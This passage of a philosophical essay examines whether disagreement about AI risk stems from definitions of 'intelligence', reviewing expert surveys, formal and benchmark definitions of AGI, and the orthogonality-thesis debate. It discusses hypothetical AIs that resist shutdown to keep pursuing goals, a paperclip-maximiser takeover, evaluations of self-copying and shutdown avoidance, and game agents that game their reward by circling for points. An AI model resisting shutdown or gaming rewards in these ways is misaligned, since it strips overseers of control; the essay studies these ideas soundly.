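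Krakovna had already said that she expects these abilities to be correlated, since all of them probably improve as developers build larger systems. So the two agree about the correlation and differ over how best to convey it. "Intelligence" conveys it quickly, but saying that a model became better at both coding and persuasion because it became more intelligent explains very little unless someone can say what changed in the model. The word may also exaggerate the correlation, since Pachocki warns that training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. It seems better to say outright that a model which improves at one kind of reasoning tends to improve at others, because people can then check how far that is true. But the reader was right that a bare list of capabilities omits this claim, which is a good reason to expect abilities that nobody asked for.

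### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Krakovna says that the word "intelligence" often derails public discussions. Giving up the word would resolve much of the disagreement about AI risk if most of that disagreement came from the word. If little of it does, people who followed her advice would get to their real disagreements sooner but would still disagree.

Different definitions are unlikely to account for the widest disagreements about AI risk, though disagreements this large can look purely verbal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people who give such estimates, known as "p(doom)", differ over whether "doom" means extinction, permanent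 disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and they have no standard method for arriving at a number. Two such estimates are therefore not strictly comparable.

One way to find out is to give both sides the same definitions and see whether they still disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

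The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 went from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but clearer language explains only part of that change at most. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give the danger more attention. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

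The two sides even agreed that something many people would call AGI would probably arrive by 2100. They used "powerful AI" to mean AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance of it by that date, and the median worried participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

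Defining the harm differently had a larger effect. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. The medians were then 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups can seem far apart or close together depending on what "AI risk" covers and by when, and replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" would not change that. The longer period probably mattered a good deal, because the groups remained far apart on a wider outcome with an earlier deadline. The worried group gave a 32% chance, and the sceptics 1%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

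Krakovna's view gets some support from the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them, though theoretical arguments rarely had. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

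The project shows that a gap of about 20 percentage points can remain even when people share definitions and argue carefully for weeks. It cannot show how much of the disagreement outside it is about the meaning of words, because everyone in it worked from shared definitions. Its 22 participants were also much more patient and better informed than most people who argue about AI.

Anthropic ran a much larger and more recent survey in August 2026. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff. They asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by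 2030, compared with 39% of the public. When the pollsters repeated the question with a new sample of the public in September, the figure was 44%.

These questions are close to the kind Krakovna recommends, since they are about tasks rather than intelligence. The remaining gap looks like a disagreement about the future. If staff merely had a looser standard for doing a task well, they should also have rated today's AI more highly, and they generally didn't. This check is weaker for the hardest tasks, because everyone would give today's AI the same rating if it fell short of both loose and strict standards. Some respondents may also have had different discoveries in mind when they read "Nobel-level".

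People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was similar among Anthropic staff and the public. Sacher and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap between the groups came from definitions, and they asked about abilities and jobs, not catastrophe. The comparison also makes the public look slightly more confident than it was, because the analysis left out adults who answered "don't know" (12–21%, depending on the question), an option that staff did not have.

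Field's survey gives more support to the idea that people disagree about what AI is. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got answers from 111, about two-thirds of them academics. The questionnaire defined AGI for everyone as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents then rated their agreement with statements such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", which 37% accepted. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and that we could always turn a badly behaved AI off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

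Field concludes that some disagreements over safety come from deeper differences in how experts conceive of AI. Those disagreements need not be about words. Two people who stopped using the words "tool" and "agent" could still disagree about whether an advanced AI would resist being turned off. Of the respondents, 35% agreed that we could always turn it off. Here, much as with Omar, the word "tool" goes along with a prediction, and the prediction, rather than the word, bears on risk.

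Unfamiliar vocabulary may contribute to the disagreement. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Also, people who already worry about AI may read more about its dangers. The survey can't show how much disagreement is due to definitions, because it didn't ask respondents what they meant by "goals" or "tools". Its response rate was low, so the respondents may have been self-selected, and they answered before much of the recent progress in AI.

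The only direct estimate comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026), which analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. The study used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair was incompatible. A disagreement counted as a root if it did not depend on another disagreement between the same two people.

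On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present or past facts and 11.1% about values. That leaves about 4% for definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover if those measures failed.

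The true share of verbal disputes may well be higher than 4%. In 18% of the pairs on existential risk, the optimist's and pessimist's conclusions were compatible. Some of these guests may have been using words differently, while others were probably discussing different dangers. If all these pairs were verbal disputes, definitions would account for about a fifth of the apparent disagreement. A language model might also mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in forecast, because a guest who expects "superintelligence" soon and one who expects it late may have different machines in mind. Fridman also tends to ask his guests what they mean, which could clear up confusions that would persist in an ordinary argument. His guests are mostly experts or close to it, so the figure may be a poor guide to the conversations that worry Krakovna.

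Definitions seem to matter more when the subject is companionship. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on human relationships contradicted each other in only about a quarter of pairs. Definitional disagreements were somewhat more common than expected from the mix of premises, although there were too few guests to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was what people want from one another. Even if they avoided the word "intelligence", they would still have to decide what counts as genuine human connection.

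## The view that "intelligence" should be given a measurable definition

Krakovna would remove the word "intelligence" from discussions of catastrophic risk. Others would keep it and define it in advance, so that people who disagree about a machine can measure its intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early attempt at such a definition in 1950.

### Turing changes the question

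Turing started from the question "Can machines think?" and refused to answer it by studying how people use the word "think". He argued that if ordinary usage settled the matter, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He proposed another question, "expressed in relatively unambiguous words", which was whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation with a judge who had to say whether it was a person or a machine.

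Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads this as conceptual engineering, in which Turing partly replaced the notion of thinking with a sharper one. Turing also anticipated the complaint Strawson later made against Carnap, admitting that he could not drop the original question altogether because "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution".

The Turing test is a poor measuring instrument. As Miłkowski points out, nobody can break it into parts and give a machine a partial score, and judges often disagree. Turing suggested in 1952 that a jury of people who were not experts on machines should decide, so the result depends on who sits on the jury. In one contest a judge took a human for a machine, explaining that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. The argument about machine intelligence continued even after a model did well on the test.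 In March 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real humans to be human, according to an article by the university's Erika Johnson.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't depend on human judges. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected definitions from psychologists and looked for common features. Most described an individual who pursues goals in surroundings they don't fully know. From this, Legg and Hutter arrived at the definition that Krakovna borrowed, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed it mathematically.

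An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one or two, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think they can describe almost any game, problem or test in this way. The agent's score is:

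Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its "universal intelligence".
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine.
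- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that we multiply the weight by the reward for each environment and add up the results.

The definition needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns, and that the score should reward this. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it earns rewards in only one environment, which is fairly complex.

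A small invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, the coin game and a simulated computer network that the agent has to break into. An agent called Gambler can expect a reward of 0.8 in the coin game and 0.2 on the network. Another, called Burglar, can expect 0.4 in the coin game and 0.9 on the network. On one reference machine the coin game takes 2 bits to describe and the network takes 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On a different reference machine those lengths are reversed. (Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ranking.)

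| Weights | Gambler's score | Burglar's score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game 1/4, network 1/16 | 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.213 | 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/16 = 0.156 |
| Coin game 1/16, network 1/4 | 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.100 | 0.4 × 1/16 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.250 |

Gambler is more intelligent with one set of weights and Burglar with the other, though neither agent has changed. A bank that wants to protect its computers should worry more about Burglar either way, and it can see that from the 0.9 without calculating a total.

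Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score on their measure. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that under a different weighting AIXI can score as close as we like to the minimum, while any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, can score close to the maximum. One of their weightings heavily favors a world in which an agent that departs from some fixed routine never receives reward again. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their weightings are contrived, but they also reported that there was no answer in sight to which reference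 machine is the natural one.

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, the score would be an unreliable guide to danger. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below that level. Hacking a hospital or talking a guard into opening a door would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe. A high score would still be a reason for concern, since an agent that learns quickly in every simple world will probably cope with many complicated ones. But a low score would not be reassuring, because a program that could only hack hospitals would also score low. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's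 razor that gives simpler environments more weight.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called building a practical test "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter had defended the gap between definition and test by comparing intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to keep a demanding definition and keep improving the tests. This is a good argument, and it applies to every definition of AGI that consists of a fixed set of benchmarks.

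### What the current definitions count

More recent definitions are easier to apply. They also count different things.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how broad their abilities are. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the grades run from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". ChatGPT and Gemini counted as "emerging AGI", roughly as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The team did not specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to establish the human standard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), however, reports that the proposal placed current systems at "competent" narrow AI, and not at any level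 of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) complains that ambiguity about the term "AGI" "fuels unproductive debates". It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the kinds of question psychologists put to people. The tests cover ten areas drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57%, with 9 points for general knowledge, the full 10 for reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories.

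The total depends on how the parts are combined, as it did for Gambler and Burglar. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored GPT-4 and GPT-5 with other kinds of average. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had scored 100 in four subjects and 0 in the fifth, culture, for an ordinary average of 80. Its geometric average, found by multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root, was only 6.3, because one very low score greatly reduces the result. A zero would normally make the geometric average zero, so the calculation evidently replaces it with a tiny number. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture, which gave it an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric average of 87.1. Someone watching for sudden jumps in ability would therefore see a modest improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 using the ordinary average, but an enormous one using the geometric average.

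Intelligence tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that such tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of routines for answering common test questions. A computer might be just such a collection, and could get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. By his definition, two programs that play a game equally well can differ in intelligence because one needed far more practice. OpenAI's charter uses "economically valuable work" as its measure instead. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a system can replace workers without matching their minds, because it is cheap, and can match human minds at things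 nobody is paid to do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale will work. They accept that general intelligence is something like the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that every way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one weighting gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. They also expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. If so, an absurd mistake wouldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a brilliant test result wouldn't show abilities beyond the kind of task tested. This seems right, but it affects total scores much more than separate ones, and we can still measure how often Burglar gets into the network.

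### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI already had general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They looked for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

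Chen and colleagues rely on cumulative evidence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they said we infer that other people understand from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best account for the evidence. Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

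They accused sceptics of demanding more from machines than from people. In reply to the objection that AI has no body, they pointed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answered the complaint that AI makes things up by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that AI needs far more examples than a child does, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That last reply amounts to rejecting Chollet's definition, because he wants to count the time taken to learn.

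Sceptics make the opposite accusation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard by redefining the term. Psychologists can test whether people shift their standards as machines improve. In a particular argument, though, a critic who is unimpressed when a machine passes a test may have changed the definition, or may have kept it and learned that the test was poor evidence for it, as many people did when a chess computer turned out to be useless at everything else. The two are hard to tell apart unless the critic wrote the definition down beforehand, which is one of the better reasons for having a measurable one.

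Several of the replies attack the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could carry on any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, knowing that a human produced an answer is relevant evidence, because we have reason to think that other people produce answers in much the way we do. Similarly, a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that many people are working hard to make imitation fruit. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) notes that engineers know a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains the model's behaviour without any need to mention intelligence, and that we have no such rival explanation for human behaviour.

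Maudlin's point is the stronger of these. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain why it solves one problem and fails at another, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how such abilities emerged. Vannacci's reasoning also seems to imply that humans will stop being intelligent once neuroscientists have explained the brain, which can't be right. Maudlin avoids this problem because he asks only for some similarity between how machines and people arrive at their answers, but he doesn't say how much similarity is required.

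Other critics questioned the definition. Daniel Story noted in Daily Nous that the article begins by defining general intelligence in terms of what humans can do, yet dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and wanted much more argument for Chen and colleagues' answer that an oracle which speaks only when asked could still be intelligent. He also suspected that they equivocated in defending minds without bodies, since people might call a disembodied alien intelligent without thinking it *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the real problem may lie with the question. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the whole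 case depends on functionalism, the theory that what a system does, not what it is made of, determines whether it has a mind.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues add some evidence from a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This matters to anyone who relies on such a model, whatever they think about intelligence. Their dismissal of AI's proofs of some open problems in mathematics as a rapid recombination of existing techniques looks weaker now. In September, the AGI Society reported, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model had produced the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had formalised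 and verified it.

### One system, several verdicts

The AGI Society compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found that none is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On ARC Prize's games it scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the set-up kept its reasoning between moves. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot account for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had set ten tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society also cautioned against crediting Astra with the proposed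 Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI said a more capable model produced it.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar comparison on a claim instead of a system. The claim, written to represent a common argument, is that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts don't apply to Astra.

| Approach | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
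|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance and breadth | "Emerging", below competent AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A full profile of mental abilities | No |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
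| Scepticism about any single definition | Nothing | Declines to answer |

The claim is appealing partly because of the phrase "well-educated adult". Someone who counts tasks can pick those at which AI beats such a person. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but set a much higher standard, requiring AI to match the person in all ten areas, including memory. Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about what the systems can do will not settle the dispute by itself, because the definitions don't measure the same thing.

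The framework behind the table grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether competent people would agree on the result of a test. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone, so the grades are one informed person's opinion, and he acknowledges that independent evaluators still need to try the framework. The differences between the verdicts are less open to doubt, because most of them follow from what each definition counts. But the verdicts can go out of date quickly. The "no" under Chollet's definition relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy, and Astra's results on the newer games are far better.

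### What a risk assessor learns from each verdict

Someone judging the danger from Astra will learn different things from these definitions, and usually more from the measurements than from the verdicts. The profile used by Hendrycks and colleagues is a good example. A model that stores no long-term memories would probably struggle to run a fraud lasting several months, unless it could keep notes. If the next model scored 8 for memory and was otherwise unchanged, the total would rise from 57% to 65%. That is still well short of AGI, but the fraud would be much more feasible.

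Chollet's approach helps answer whether people can defend themselves by doing something unexpected. Omar, the budget manager from the earlier example, thought that hospital staff could outmanoeuvre a machine that adapts slowly. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a reason to doubt that, though a hospital is much messier than a game. A verdict based on economically valuable work is more informative about unemployment and the loss of bargaining power, and would be one of the most useful for a labour ministry.

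According to Aguilera Briones, DeepMind's scheme grades autonomy separately from performance and breadth, which most of the others don't do. Chen and colleagues also treat autonomy as separate from intelligence. But Danks told Johnson that AI systems can now affect the world dramatically without a human in between, and the group considers responsible design and shared governance urgent for that reason. A reader who is persuaded by their argument that AGI is here still doesn't know how much these systems do unsupervised, which may matter more than whether they count as AGI.

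A verdict on a released model can also be falsely reassuring about the company that made it. The AGI Society was right not to count the Navier–Stokes proof in Astra's favour, but the important news for a risk assessor was OpenAI's statement that it had a stronger model in-house.

Aguilera Briones designed the framework to judge claims that AGI has arrived, and notes that a definition meant to trigger protective action would need different qualities. It should take effect early and tolerate some false alarms, as a smoke detector does. This fits Carnap's view that a concept should be judged by its purpose. A good scientific definition of AGI could therefore be a bad safety threshold, or the reverse.

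None of these measures shows what a system will try to do. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards, so the score shows how well an agent pursues the goals it is given. An agent that protects a network could therefore have the same universal intelligence as one that destroys it.

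## The view that the risk argument depends on what intelligence is

Legg and Hutter's formula separates how well an agent achieves goals from which goals it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based part of his case for worrying about AI on a similar separation. Some philosophers reply that this separation holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence, and that a machine with only that kind could not threaten humanity. If they are right, people have to ask what kind of intelligence a dangerous machine would have before they avoid the word, as Krakovna advises, or choose whichever definition is easiest to measure.

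### The standard argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the separation of intelligence from goals the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, there could be an agent at almost any point. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including the people, into paperclips.

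The thesis is one of two premises in the standard argument for existential risk, as reconstructed by Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise goes back at least to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I.J. Good gave a reason to expect this. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind.

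The second premise matters because a superintelligence bound to be good would pose little threat. As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, the argument requires that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. This conflicts with a tradition associated with Immanuel Kant, in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it.

### The charge of equivocation

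Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we interpret them charitably. But they object that "intelligence" then means something different in each premise, so the conclusion does not follow.

In the first premise of the risk argument, "intelligence" means what proponents of this view call general intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, so it sounds like a greater degree of human intelligence. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding effective means to whatever goals a system has. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) confirms that Bostrom has this skill in mind here, and not a kind of rationality that already includes good values. A chess program has some of this skill because it can search for the best move without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

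Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, and any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, it doesn't follow that general intelligence can go with any goal. General intelligence might also include something that rules out certain goals. Similarly, any degree of physical strength can go with any temperament, and a good nurse needs some strength, but a good nurse can't have just any temperament, because nursing also takes patience.

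Müller and Cannon therefore try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout.

| Meaning of "intelligence" in both premises | Premise 1: people could not control it | Premise 2: it can go with any goals |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because such a machine could rethink its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because such a machine might be stuck in one task | Plausible |

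If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they doubt the second premise. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a mistake, and a mind far better than ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first claim. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays both better than any human but poses no existential risk, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that more computing power would help. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a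 battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. But they see no reason why such a machine would realise "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and never realise "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind, though they add that they could well be wrong. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

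### Can a machine think broadly and keep a narrow goal?

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Finding the best means to a goal often involves considering the wider situation. The general who gives up a battle does so to win the war, and a machine could likewise study power stations, computer networks and human psychology purely to make paperclips. Häggström finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

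He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard to decide whether another goal would be better. Suppose it is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead, and expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it keeps that goal.

Häggström gives examples of exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, in Sweden. The machine gives up its goal because doing so results in the most paperclips.

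Häggström also replies that a Go-playing machine could consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go, but if it judges importance by its own goal, it will conclude that nothing is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and it could likewise make this machine less likely to believe that anything matters more than Go.

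This is a good answer to the charge of equivocation, because it uses one sense of "intelligence" throughout. However, it assumes the machine has a stable final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligence couldn't rise above paperclips, Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been something more complicated all along. He admits this is slightly circular. If every change of goal shows that the old goal was not really final, nobody could ever observe a machine changing its final goal. We would still need to know whether the systems developers build have goals this stable. Häggström is unsure whether humans have final goals at all.

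Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers some evidence from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a numerical reward and the system learns to maximize it. The same methods work with almost any reward. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to score by moving in circles forever instead of playing as the designers intended, and getting better at scoring did not make them pursue anything more sensible.

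That is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because these game-playing systems could not think about their goals. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they could not, broad ability would put some limits on which goals a system could have.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That may well be true of organisms, but those values can still be dangerous to others, as a wolf's are to sheep.

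### What if the machine discovers what is right?

Häggström sees one serious gap in his own case. What he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. If all three are true, we should expect the paperclip machine to give up its goal.

He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true and would keep us safe, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. But even a moral machine might not keep us safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then replace human beings with some arrangement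 of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

The last part of the Tall Order resembles moral internalism, which in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 41% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Together, these views seem to imply that a machine that knew right from wrong would want to do right.

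Dung argues that internalism does not guarantee that a superintelligence would act morally, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good advice, but feel no inclination to do what she says is right. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would deny that she is making sincere moral judgements. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung writes "is not comforting."

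### The argument without the word

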